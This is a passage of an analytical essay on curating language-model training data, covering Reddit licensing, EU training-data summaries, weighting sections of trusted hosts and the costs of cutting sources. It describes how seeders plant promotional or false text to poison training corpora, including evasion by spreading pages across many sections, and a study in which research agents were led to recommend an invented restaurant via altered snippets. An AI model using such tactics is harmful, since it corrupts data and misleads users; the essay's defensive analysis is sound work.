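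Reddit helped its case by describing the specific limits its licence put on Google's use of its posts. By contrast, Google had lost an early round of its own suit against SerpApi, one of the scrapers, after alleging little more than that it held licences. According to the law blog internetcases, other sellers with well-documented terms are likely to benefit. The judge also gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, which he thought helps people speak frankly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

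If Reddit's description of the scraping is right, the unlicensed route is easier than the licensed one for someone planting posts to influence training data. Scrapers copy only the posts that Google shows, so skill at ranking in search is useful again. They see a few sentences of a post without its full voting record, and they aren't notified when the author deletes it.

Reddit also plans to put most of its content behind a login, with a first test planned in some markets outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026). Reddit says this is partly to protect its data. Fewer developers would then get Reddit's text, and those that did would be more likely to get the votes and notices with it.

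### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers who have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 to publish a summary of its training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's form for the summary has separate parts for public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

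The form requires the most detail about scraping. Developers must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, developers must say whether they have commercial agreements with rightsholders and which kinds of content, such as text or images, the agreements cover. They don't have to name the sellers or give amounts.

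A developer that scraped a great deal from Reddit would therefore have to list reddit.com, while one that licensed the same posts could answer "yes" and "text". One argument for this difference is that a seller already knows about its own contract and doesn't need a public form to enforce its rights. But outside researchers also learn less from the form about a source that a developer has paid for. Developers who train on posts from their own services must describe those services in general terms, so Meta would have to mention its social networks.

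The list of domains also couldn't show whether the roach guide was in a corpus, because an entry for forbes.com would cover both the magazine's reporting and the guides. The compulsory questions about processing concern website owners' opt-outs and illegal content, so a developer can complete the form without describing its quality filters.

Hugging Face published a completed summary for SmolLM3, a small open model it built from public datasets. Anyone can check those datasets, but none of them is a paid feed. Summaries from companies that buy feeds will help show how those feeds are filtered only if the companies volunteer more than the form requires.

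### What the payment does to the buyer's incentives

Under a flat annual fee, a buyer pays nothing extra to use one more post, and leaving out half of what it bought would probably raise questions inside the company. Reddit's members write about 4.4 billion posts and comments a year, based on its count for the second half of 2025. Google's $60 million annual fee comes to about 1.4 cents for each new one, even if the archive is worth nothing. At that price, a buyer won't have people read the posts, so it will either filter them automatically or take everything.

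People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, has called his company's deal with OpenAI "all-you-can-eat" and its deal with Microsoft "a la carte." Paying for use gives the buyer a reason to be selective. It could also encourage publishers to produce whatever chatbots use most, which would suit those that specialize in cheap how-to guides. Pay-per-use deals might therefore reduce the amount of poor text in training feeds while increasing the amount of poor text that publishers write for live answers.

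A curator who finds planted text in a public crawl can delete it from one corpus, but a customer with a licensing contract can report the accounts to Reddit, which can check their network addresses and remove their posts at the source. Reddit has reason to respond to such reports while Google's renewal is under discussion. However, it earns far more from advertising, and a thorough purge of paid promoters might also remove people whom advertisers count as active users. The customer also has to notice the campaign first. On r/biohackers, the volunteer moderators noticed it, and they have no contract with the AI companies.

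## Ways to give less weight to part of a trusted platform

A curator who distrusts the roach guide can still trust other parts of forbes.com. The curator can judge the quality of one section, meaning any part of a host that can be treated separately, and train on less of it. Some curators have published accounts of doing this with parts of Reddit. Curators could use most of the other methods below with data they already have, but there is no public example of anyone using them on a training corpus.

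### Choosing the unit

| Section | What the curator needs | Where it fails | Documented use in choosing training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | The page's address | It may also hold the publisher's own work | Yes, in experiments |
| Directory | The address, and knowledge of who runs the directory | Partners can move, and publishers use the same layout themselves | None known |
| Subreddit | The subreddit's name | Planted and honest posts share it | Yes |
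| Author | A byline or account name | New names cost nothing | None known |
| Date | The date of publication | The crawler records only when it fetched the page | None known for part of a host |

Subdomains are the easiest part of a platform to give less weight. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia's mobile site separately from its main English site among the sources of a web corpus. Treating subdomains as separate sources would also separate the 32 subdomains that carried the HaiEnergy press releases from the newspapers they belonged to.

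A curator has to do some research to find out who writes the pages in a directory, because its address doesn't show whether they come from a partner or the publisher's own staff. If the curator gives that directory less weight, a partner can also move to another one, which the curator will only find by looking for it in the next crawl.

*Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) excluded 26,123 subreddits by name. The list combined several existing lists of banned subreddits with any subreddit where more than a tenth of the posts were tagged as adult content. It was meant to screen out abuse and pornography, so it wouldn't have caught r/biohackers, but a list of subreddits with a promotion problem would work the same way.

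Curators can weight a site's articles by date when its owner or methods change. CNET, a technology news site, got a new owner in October 2020 and began publishing AI-written articles in November 2022, so a curator might reasonably trust its 2015 articles more than its 2023 ones. In the extreme case, someone buys an expired domain and fills it with unrelated content. Google has a separate spam rule for this, with the example of casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

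An author's name is the only one of these units that curators can use to track an outsider across hosts. Articles by "Margaux Blanchard" appeared in six publications, and each article was probably too small a part of its host to attract attention. But a seeder who knows that curators track names will use a new name each time.

Smaller sections are better at separating good text from bad. They also contain fewer pages, so the curator has less evidence about each one.

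### Estimating a section's quality

Suppose auditors, who might be people or a language model, read a random sample of pages from a section and grade each from 0 to 1. If they have read only five pages, their average could easily be bad luck, and the curator would want to give some weight to what is known about the rest of the host. Statisticians have a standard method for this, called shrinkage:

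estimate = (n × section's average + k × host's mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of pages the auditors read in the section, and k is a constant that sets how much evidence the curator wants before the section's pages outweigh the host's reputation. When n equals k, the section's pages and the host's mean count equally. The formula illustrates how a curator could reason, and the numbers below are invented.

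Suppose the host's mean score is 0.8, the weight k on that mean is 20, and the audited pages in the section average 0.3. With fifty audited pages, the section's score is (50 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.8) / 70, or 0.44. With five, it is (5 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.8) / 25, or 0.70.

| Pages audited in the section | Estimated quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.35 |

A curator can calculate k, usually by dividing the variance of page grades within a section by the variance of the sections' true averages across the host. If pages typically lie 0.4 from their section's average, and sections typically lie 0.09 from the host's mean, k is about 20. If sections typically lie 0.2 from the mean, k falls to 4, and five bad pages bring the estimate down to 0.52. A newspaper with one set of editors should therefore have a high k. Medium should have a very low one, because the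 quality of one stranger's article is little evidence of the quality of the next stranger's.

Audits take a lot of time on a platform with many sections. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes a study of the values people express in 11,616 subreddits. Reading 50 posts from each at a minute a post would take about 9,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A language model could do it quickly, but it would have to check something other than style. The model that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu readily gave high scores to pages with an encyclopedic tone, and it would probably do the same for a roach guide written by a professional.

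### Scoring whole domains

A related idea is to score whole domains and train on the best ones. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) tested a way to do this without auditors. They measured how well 90 existing language models predicted sample pages from 9,841 domains. They ranked a domain highly if the models that predicted its pages well also tended to do well on benchmarks. They then took all the text from the top domain, then from the next, until they had as much as they needed.

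In tests with small models, this matched the best classifier from DataComp-LM, at least when the researchers added a page-level step. They trained a classifier to recognise pages like those on the chosen domains and used it to pick individual pages, which worked slightly better than taking the domains whole.

Shum and colleagues compared the two approaches with their own method, which scores documents individually. They trained models of one billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, chosen from a pool ten times that size, and averaged the results of seven tests.

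| How the researchers chose the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.1 |
| Whole domains | 28.6 |
| Pages that resemble those on the best domains | 29.3 |
| Individual documents | 33.4 |

Selecting whole domains worked barely better than selecting at random. About 1,500 domains filled the quota, and Wikipedia, which had a middling score, was probably left out. The Guardian's share of the text rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, and forbes.com made up 0.43%. Shum and colleagues attribute the weak result to the loss of variety and to the poor pages that come in with a good domain's better ones. Parasite SEO benefits from the same problem, because a method that accepts forbes.com as a whole would accept its partners' guides along with its journalism.

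The comparison isn't entirely fair to domain scores. Shum and colleagues based their document scores on six related models instead of 90 assorted ones, and they think the assortment added noise. Their pool had also gone through rule-based filtering and deduplication, and Thrush and colleagues also found no benefit on a heavily filtered pool. Still, the gap is large enough that I would use a section's estimate to adjust its pages' scores rather than replace them.

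### Spreading out

The formula gives a new section the host's full reputation until someone audits it. A seeder can exploit this by publishing a little in many places.

Suppose a seeder has 500 poor pages on a host, each of which would get a grade of 0.3, and auditors read one page in ten. If all 500 are in one section, the auditors read about 50 of them and the section's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.44. If the seeder spreads them over 100 new sections of five pages each, the auditors still read about 50, but usually only one in any section they reach. That one page lowers the section's estimate to 0.78, and sections with no audited pages stay at 0.80, so the seeder avoids almost all of the reduction.

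Reading more pages helps little. Auditors who read all five pages in a section know how bad those pages are and can throw them out, but their estimate for the section's next page is still 0.70.

A curator could start new sections below the host's mean, for example at the average value that earlier new sections turned out to deserve. If that average were 0.6, five bad pages would lower the estimate to 0.54. Honest newcomers would also start at 0.6, which is unfair to many of them, but they could raise their estimates by publishing good pages.

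Another defence is to require a minimum size. Thrush and colleagues left out any domain with fewer than 25 pages in their sample, and the Reddit values study dropped subreddits with fewer than 5,000 subscribers or 250 posts and comments. Both did this to get reliable measurements, not to keep seeders out, but a minimum size would also exclude a seeder's hundred tiny forums, along with many small, honest ones. It wouldn't affect a seeder who posts five times in each of a hundred large subreddits, because five planted posts among thousands of good ones hardly change the average.

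Grouping pages by what they promote would work better against that kind of seeder than dividing up the host. All the posts recommending one peptide seller would then count as a section, wherever they appear. The r/biohackers moderators did something like this when they restricted a whole topic. Grouping pages this way requires the curator to already suspect the product.

### Google's four factors in a corpus

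Google's reviewers look at presentation, quality, authorship and duplication to judge whether a host controls a section. They see live pages, whereas a training data curator usually works with extracted text.

| Factor | Can a curator check it in extracted text? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | No, because extraction removes design and menus | The stored page code |
| Quality | Yes, with a classifier | Comparing the section with the rest of the host |
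| Authorship | Partly, if the byline survives | Searching for the author elsewhere |
| Duplication | Yes, if the curator checks before removing copies | Copies on other hosts |

Common Crawl stores the code of each page, which a curator can use to recover some of the presentation. Parts of a host that run on different publishing software usually have recognisably different code, and a program could also check whether the home page links to the section. These signs are weak by themselves, since a newspaper's editors can still oversee a section that runs on separate software.

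Quality scores are easy to compute, but a classifier may well score a partner's how-to guides higher than the newspaper's own reports, so a curator who looked only for sections with unusually low scores would miss the guides. A sudden difference in scores between sections, in either direction, is more informative because it suggests that different people wrote the text.

Authorship is the hardest signal to check automatically. In the Sports Illustrated case, the clue was that an author's portrait was for sale, and extracted text wouldn't include the portrait. A curator could flag authors whose names appear nowhere else, but this would also flag most people who write one article for a local paper.

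A curator would have to combine the four factors, as Google's reviewers do. Curators already compute quality scores and find duplicates for other reasons, but none has published a comparison of sections on the same host using either method.

### Sponsorship labels and bylines

Many hosts tell readers when an outsider supplied a page. A curator can use those notices only if they remain after extraction and deduplication.

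Nobody has published a test of how often notices survive extraction. They usually sit above or below the article, where an extraction program may treat them as boilerplate, like a menu. Common Crawl also never records notices added by a script, just as it misses automatically placed advertisements.

Deduplication then removes much of what is left. The last deduplication step for Dolma's web pages drops repeated paragraphs, and it removed 18.7% of paragraphs. *Dolma* gives the example of a byline that appears under all of one author's articles. A notice such as "our newsroom did not write this", printed in the same words on a thousand partner pages, is the kind of text this step removes, so labeling sponsored pages more consistently makes the labels more likely to be removed.

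Dolma's curators also replaced email addresses with a placeholder to protect people's privacy. That was sensible, but an email address was one of the clues that showed who ran USA Today's Blueprint section.

A curator can look for labels in the stored page before extracting its text, including labels in the code that readers never see, and save the result in a separate field. Google treats paid links as spam unless the publisher marks them "sponsored" or "nofollow" in the page's code, so publishers who care about search have a strong reason to mark them. A program can count these marks whatever language the page is in. However, "nofollow" has other uses, and a seeder who only wants a claim in the training text doesn't need to include a link.

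Giving labelled pages less weight would also put honest sponsors at a disadvantage to people like the stock promoter who wrote for Forbes under an ordinary contributor's biography. It is safer to use the labels to find which sections outsiders write for, and then audit those sections.

### Copies on several hosts

The same text on 32 newspapers' sites is strong evidence that no single newspaper wrote it. Curators could notice this, but they normally discard the evidence when they remove duplicates, and the remaining copy then looks like an original. Dolma's curators first removed repeated captures of the same web address, which made up 53.2% of documents. They then removed identical texts at different addresses, such as one news article in several online newspapers. This second step removed 14.9% of the remaining documents, including empty pages.

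A curator could instead record which hosts each text appeared on before deleting the duplicates. This adds very little work, because the pipeline has to find the duplicates anyway.

The number of copies isn't enough. An Associated Press report may appear on hundreds of sites too, and it is some of the best text on them, which is presumably why Google exempts news that one publication takes from another. The pattern across many texts is more useful. For two subdomains A and B, the curator can work out

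overlap = number of texts on both A and B / number of texts on A or B

Two newspapers that subscribe to the same wire service also publish many articles of their own, so their overlap should be modest. Two subdomains that FinancialContent fills should have an overlap close to 1. A curator could therefore find the whole network without knowing about the company, and treat it as one source with one quality estimate instead of 32 small sections that each start with a newspaper's reputation.

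The same comparison also works between a host's pages and a seller's. Google has a spam rule against affiliate pages that copy product descriptions from the merchant, and these copies are easy to find if the merchant's page is also in the crawl.

Giving less weight to duplicated text fails once the supplier has a language model rewrite the text for each host. The method is likely to catch press releases, whose senders want identical copies everywhere, and to miss anyone trying to hide.

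### What Reddit's records add

Curators who have Reddit's own data, not just saved pages, can use the judgements of its moderators and members. Curators have already documented using some of these judgements.

Dolma's curators discarded posts that moderators had removed or authors had deleted. Social scientists routinely do the same. In *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the subreddit r/antiwork, researchers dropped comments from bots and the placeholders that remained for removed comments, keeping 96.1% of about 12 million comments. *SWEAT* (2021), on how communities use words differently, describes dropping posts marked "removed" or "deleted" and posts from known bot accounts.

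Removal is good evidence against a single post, but a subreddit's total number of removals is hard to interpret. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes a collection of nearly three million removed comments from the 100 subreddits that removed the most. The totals ranged from 5,616 for r/jailbreak to 184,168 for r/The_Donald. A high total may mean that a subreddit attracts bad posts, is large, or has diligent moderators, and diligent moderation is a reason to trust the posts that remain. A subreddit with no removals might have no working moderators.

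That study used removed comments to train classifiers that recognise rule-breaking. A curator could train one on removed advertising and apply it to subreddits with weaker moderation. The classifier would learn only from campaigns that moderators had noticed.

An account's history helps against careless spammers, but not against those who buy old accounts. Votes are an even weaker signal, because a spammer could spend less than 20 cents to buy the ten up-votes that the Reddit values study required. A curator who records scores at several different times can at least look for sudden jumps.

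Dolma's curators made two other choices that affect planted comments, though neither uses these signals. They dropped Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, which would exclude a quick plug of two or three sentences. They also treated each comment as a separate document, because small models trained on that format scored better than those trained on whole threads. A long planted comment therefore enters the corpus separated from any replies in which other members call it an advertisement.

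### Waiting

Most of the evidence on Reddit against a post appears after people have read it, so a curator could wait some months before using new posts. No curator has described doing this on purpose.

Waiting only helps if the curator collects the post again afterward, because an old copy doesn't change. To choose how long to wait, a curator could save a sample of posts every week, record when each one disappears, and pick the point after which few more disappear.

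Waiting would also help with news sites. A month's delay would have kept out Wired's Blanchard article but not Business Insider's two essays, which stayed up for about four months. A delay doesn't help with pages that nobody challenges, and the partner guides on forbes.com were online for years.

The delay leaves the model with less information about recent events. A curator could limit this by delaying only content from open platforms and including news from publishers' own reporters straight away.

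### Dropping, sampling or labelling

Suppose the curator now has an estimate of 0.44 for a section on a host with a mean of 0.8. The simplest response is to drop the section, as Dolma's curators did with their list of subreddits. That keeps out any claim planted in that section, but it also throws out whatever good text the section has.

The curator could instead include each page with a probability that depends on the estimate. Dividing 0.44 by 0.8 would mean keeping 55% of the pages. This reduces how much planted text the model sees, but it is a poor way of keeping a particular claim out. If 20 pages make the same claim and the curator keeps each with a probability of only 10%, the chance that at least one gets in is

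1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

A seeder can also make up for the lower rate by publishing more. A fixed limit on the number of items taken from each community limits this. The Reddit values study, for example, randomly sampled 1,000 items from each large subreddit to save computing time. With such a limit, a subreddit gets no more text into the corpus by growing, but someone who floods it would still take up more of the 1,000 places, leaving fewer for its honest members.

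The third choice is to keep the text and put a distinct source label in front of it. Pages by Forbes's reporters might start with "forbes.com" and its partner's pages with "forbes.com, partner section". This builds on metadata conditioning, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on artificial data suggest that a model can learn by itself to use one group of documents less. Labelling suits doubtful cases because the model can still learn from the partner's guides if they turn out to be good.

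Labelling may have another advantage. If a model repeats labelled text less readily when the label is absent, it might mention the guide's product only when someone asked about Forbes's partner section. Nobody has tested this with planted claims, and there is no public example of a curator labelling a suspect section. Until someone tests it, I would drop a section that auditors know contains planted text and label one that merely looks different from its host.

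### How a mixing method would set the rates

A curator who prefers to sample less has to choose a rate for each section. The best rate depends on both the quality of the pages and how much similar text the corpus already has. Developers of language models now use experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to include.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3's mixture of topics in *Olmix*. They fit a formula to the results of small trial models, each with 30 million parameters, to predict performance from the mixture, and then search for the mixture with the best prediction. Models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in much the same order as models with a billion, but models with one million were unreliable.

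Dividing the data into m groups requires training 3(m + 1) small models, so the 24 topics in the main experiments needed 75. Treating the 11,616 subreddits of the values study as separate groups would take almost 35,000. A curator would therefore have to sort sections into a few groups by estimated quality, such as "trusted Reddit" and "doubtful Reddit".

Splitting an existing group like this takes little compute. Chen and colleagues keep the proportions among the unaffected groups, and recalculate only their combined share and the shares of the new groups. Splitting Reddit in two would leave three shares to calculate, which by the same rule would take 12 small models. In a test with five changes to the groups, ending with 64, this method needed 74% fewer small models than starting again each time and kept 95% of the improvement. They tested groups defined by topic and by source, but not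 parts of a single host.

This method has a serious weakness as a defence against seeders, because it looks for the mixture that gives the best results on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. A false claim about a peptide won't change those results, and a well-written partner guide may improve them. Used alone, the method could easily give the doubtful section a larger share than the trusted one.

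So the curator's estimate has to enter as a limit that the search isn't allowed to exceed. Chen and colleagues already include limits of this kind, for a different purpose. A good mixture may call for more text of some type than exists, and repeating the same documents too often makes the model worse, so they restrict the repetition. A curator could set a stricter limit for a doubtful section:

largest share = r × (tokens in the section) / (tokens in the whole training run)

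Here r is the most times, on average, that the model may see each page. With r at 0.5, a doubtful section of one billion tokens could supply at most 0.05% of a training run of one trillion tokens. The search could still assign it a smaller share. The curator would set r from the audits or, for a new, unaudited section, according to how far they trusted it because of the host's reputation.

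## What a corpus loses when part of a platform is cut

A curator who drops or limits a doubtful section also loses the honest text in it. How much that matters depends on what replaces that text in training. If the curator has far more good text than the training run needs, other pages fill the gap, and the loss is only the difference in value between the honest text and its replacement. If good text is scarce, nothing similar takes its place.

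### Whole sites that opted out

The most direct measurement comes from websites that refuse AI crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from the FineWeb-Edu corpus the documents from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, barred the AI crawlers on the researchers' list, which included those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. This removed 8% of the tokens. Forbes.com was among the 50 sites that lost the most documents, so a partner's guides there would have been removed along with the magazine's reporting.

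They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version, using 100 billion tokens each time, so the second model was trained on other pages in place of the missing ones. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% |
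| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The differences are too small to mean much. The score on one test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 52.2% to 57.5% when the opted-out sites were missing. Without that test, the average score falls by 0.3 points instead of rising by 0.3.

Part of the explanation is that blogs and other sites had republished the newspaper's text. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-gram (a run of 50 words or word pieces) with a New York Times article, and 0.267% still did after the removal. Planted text survives in the same way. A curator who cuts the newspaper subdomains that carried the HaiEnergy press releases may still have copies from the campaign's own sites.

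### Specialised and specific knowledge

The results were less reassuring for medicine. Fan and colleagues took the model trained without the opted-out sites and trained it a little longer, in some runs adding back the missing text from one field. The medical text came from nine sites, including the publisher BioMed Central and the consumer health site WebMD. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding this text raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on claims about science and public health from 44.5% to 46.9%. After only 100 billion tokens, adding it lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by 0.6 points.

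Adding back the news sites or the maths and science sites made no consistent difference. Medicine may have mattered more because it is a specialised subject, or because the medical sites held more text: about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science.

A model can also keep its general ability and lose particular facts. Fan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model trained on everything scored 28.9%, and the one trained without the opted-out sites scored 27.5%. Both barely beat guessing, so the first model had little knowledge to lose. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 89.8%.

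Larger models memorise more readily, so a large commercial model may lose more from a missing archive than a smaller one would. It may also benefit more from the removal of a false claim. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the loss grows with model size.

They also removed whole sites, and nobody has published the same experiment for part of a site. Cutting a section removes less text, so average scores should move less, but the section may hold an unusual kind of text, such as the roach guide. Wettig and colleagues predicted which mixture of pages would best prepare a small model for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. That mixture had many more tutorials, and more pages on home and hobbies, than the web does. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave a HellaSwag score of 56.0%, lower than the 57.5% from random selection. Changing the mixture of topics and formats raised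 the score to 62.5%.

A curator who dropped every partner-run directory of household advice would lose a useful kind of page, though the web has plenty of other household advice.

### Removing one source at a time

No published experiment seems to have removed only Reddit's own posts. The closest is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They sorted the 22 sources of the Pile, an open corpus, into nine groups and, for each group, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest of the corpus. They then trained each model further on answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

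| Group removed | Share of the text | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social sources | 1.2% | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 |

The pages linked from Reddit had passed the three-karma rule. Removing them lowered the score by about 0.2 points for each 1% of the corpus removed, the same as removing Common Crawl. Removing books lowered it by twice as much. On this rough measure, the pages Reddit's voters picked were no more valuable than an ordinary crawl of the web.

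When Longpre and colleagues removed the social sources, barely 1% of the text, scores fell by 3.7 points on questions about web pages and rose by 3.5 points on academic questions. They ran each experiment only once, so the figures are noisy, and I wouldn't read anything into an average change of less than a point or two.

The result for Common Crawl is more reliable and fits with the opt-out study. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9, while removing the academic sources raised them by 2.2. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the broad web sources cover much of what the academic ones contain.

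### When there is little else to read

Smaller languages have fewer substitutes for any one newspaper than English does. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues worked with Norway's National Library, which has digitised about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without books and newspapers whose publishers control the rights.

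With the same amount of training, the model that also had the books and newspapers scored 6.73% higher on average than the one without. In a separate test, the researchers trained the second model further on newspapers alone, which raised its average by 6.37%. That figure is harder to interpret because the newspaper model had 10,000 more training steps than the 64,000-step model it was compared with. But extra training doesn't guarantee a gain, since 10,000 extra steps on fiction lowered the average by 1.40%.

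The benefit of the books and newspapers nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. They suggest that its earlier training data either included so much text that more added little, or already included similar material.

The project also ended up running a small, unplanned test of removal. After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, some of which were in the corpus that left out protected material. The researchers removed about a billion of that corpus's 40 billion words, trained again, and report that the new models performed about as well as the old ones. So even in Norwegian, a cut of 2 or 3% may not affect scores, but losing most of the country's edited prose probably would.

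### Research agents that stop reading user-written pages

Blocking a platform has also had a downside in live search. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Without posting anything online, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one user-written page that came up often. The added words recommended something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca.

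| Share of runs, depending on the agent | |
|---|---|
| The altered page came up | 57–76% |
| The report cited the page | 34–61% |
| The report named the invented thing | 22–37% |
| The report named it, counting only runs where the page came up | 38–51% |

The abstract calls the last figure a citation rate, but in the results it is the share of reports that named the invented thing.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, Wikipedia and Medium, on one of the agents. This stops the attack because the agent never sees the altered page. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The reports' average grade from a language model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

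The researchers conclude that blocking makes the reports worse. They measured a small loss, but argue that their measures don't capture well what people's first-hand accounts add. That is plausible, though they haven't shown it.

This is only an analogy for training. In live search, an agent reads the planted sentence while writing its answer, and the 13 words make up about a third of a typical snippet once added. In a training corpus, the same words would be mixed with billions of others, and the model would answer months later without access to the page. A wrong cut is also easier to undo in live search than in a trained model.

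### How concentration sets the cost

None of these experiments included planted text in the part that the researchers cut. To weigh the loss against the benefit of cutting a section, a curator also has to know how much of the planted text is in it.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 documents, of which seeders wrote 20,000 (2%), and the curator deletes a section that holds 50,000 documents (5%). In one case, 60% of the seeded documents are in that section, and in the other, the seeders have spread theirs evenly over the platform.

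| | 60% of seeded text in the section | Seeded text spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded documents removed | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Good documents removed | 38,000 | 49,000 |
| Good documents lost for each seeded one | about 3 | 49 |
| Seeded share of what remains | 0.84% | 2% |

When the seeding is even, the cut achieves nothing, because the remaining 95% of the platform is just as contaminated as before. The general rule is short. If s is the seeded share of the platform, a is the section's share of its documents, and c is the share of all seeded documents that are in the section, then

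seeded share of the section = p = s × c / a

good documents lost for each seeded one = (1 − p) / p

In the first case, p is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.05, or 24%. A curator willing to lose up to ten good documents for each seeded one should cut the section if p is at least 1/11. With these numbers, p reaches 1/11 when the section holds about 23% of the platform's seeded text.

Keeping a random half of the section removes 6,000 seeded documents and 19,000 good ones, the same ratio as cutting the whole section. The curator can improve that ratio only by drawing the section's boundary better or by judging individual pages inside it.

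Even in the favourable case, 8,000 seeded documents remain. If they all carried the same hidden trigger, there would be 32 times as many as the 250 documents that Graf and colleagues took as a possible target. More likely, they belong to many sellers with different products, and the cut would stop some sellers completely and miss others.

### Where seeding is concentrated

Nobody has measured c for any of the routes onto trusted hosts, but how each route works gives a fair idea.

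Press releases on newspaper subdomains and guides in partner-run directories are the easiest to cut because they are separate from the newspaper's own journalism. A curator who cut them would lose some honest company announcements and any good guides.

Invented freelancers are at the other extreme, since any section containing one of Margaux Blanchard's articles would also contain a great deal of real journalism. Contributors to Forbes fall in between. A curator can remove the articles of a contributor known to have taken money, but acting on a suspicion that some contributors take money would mean removing the work of about 2,000 people. The same is true of accounts on Medium and LinkedIn, where a seeder can also open a new account after one is removed.

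Believers in "awakened" chatbot personas set up their own subreddits, so a curator could drop those and lose little else. On r/biohackers, however, sellers and honest members share the same threads. A moderator there told 404 Media about a thread in which what seemed to be an ordinary person worried about cholesterol posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app once replies had built up. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind the thread and also used bots to comment. Deleting such a thread also deletes any sincere advice in the replies.

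Removing particular authors may not work much better. In the buying threads of the kitchen-knife subreddits, removing the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often would still leave almost 90% of the brand mentions.

Sellers who want to reach research agents have a reason to post on the same pages, because agents keep returning to them. For each of the three agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. Someone who wants to reach training data gains nothing from a popular thread, since any page that gets into the corpus will do. I therefore expect seeding aimed at training to be spread over more pages than seeding aimed at search, so removing it would mean cutting more of the platform.

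### Whose writing goes

The averages also don't show who wrote the good documents. Suppose a subreddit for people with a rare illness has 3,000 documents. That is 0.3% of the example platform, too little for the loss to show up on any general test. But those documents might be most of what the whole corpus has by people living with the illness. Such a forum is also an attractive place to sell supplements, so a curator may well have reason to distrust it.

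Automatic selection has favoured some writers over others. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive text in language models and their training data, notes that choosing pages by Reddit votes favours the tastes of Reddit's users, who are more often men. It adds that filters for offensive language could remove text by African American authors, because the classifier behind them has a known racial bias. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the C4 corpus contains little English text from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria. A curator who then cut sections with low quality scores could easily remove more writing by the same groups.

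New authors are at a disadvantage because, like seeders, they have young accounts, few votes and no record elsewhere. Leaving new authors out also makes the corpus older, since people who have just joined a platform write about current things. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on material written well before or after their training text, and that further training on the task didn't make up for it. The problem was worse in larger models.

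One newspaper's website may supply much of the edited text in a small language, while English has thousands of newspapers. A general rule, such as dropping any section where more than a tenth of the audited pages look planted, would therefore harm coverage of small languages more than coverage of English. Before cutting a section, a curator can measure how much of the corpus's text on that subject or in that language comes from the section. If most of that text does, it would be better to have people who know the subject or language read the section and remove planted pages one at a time.
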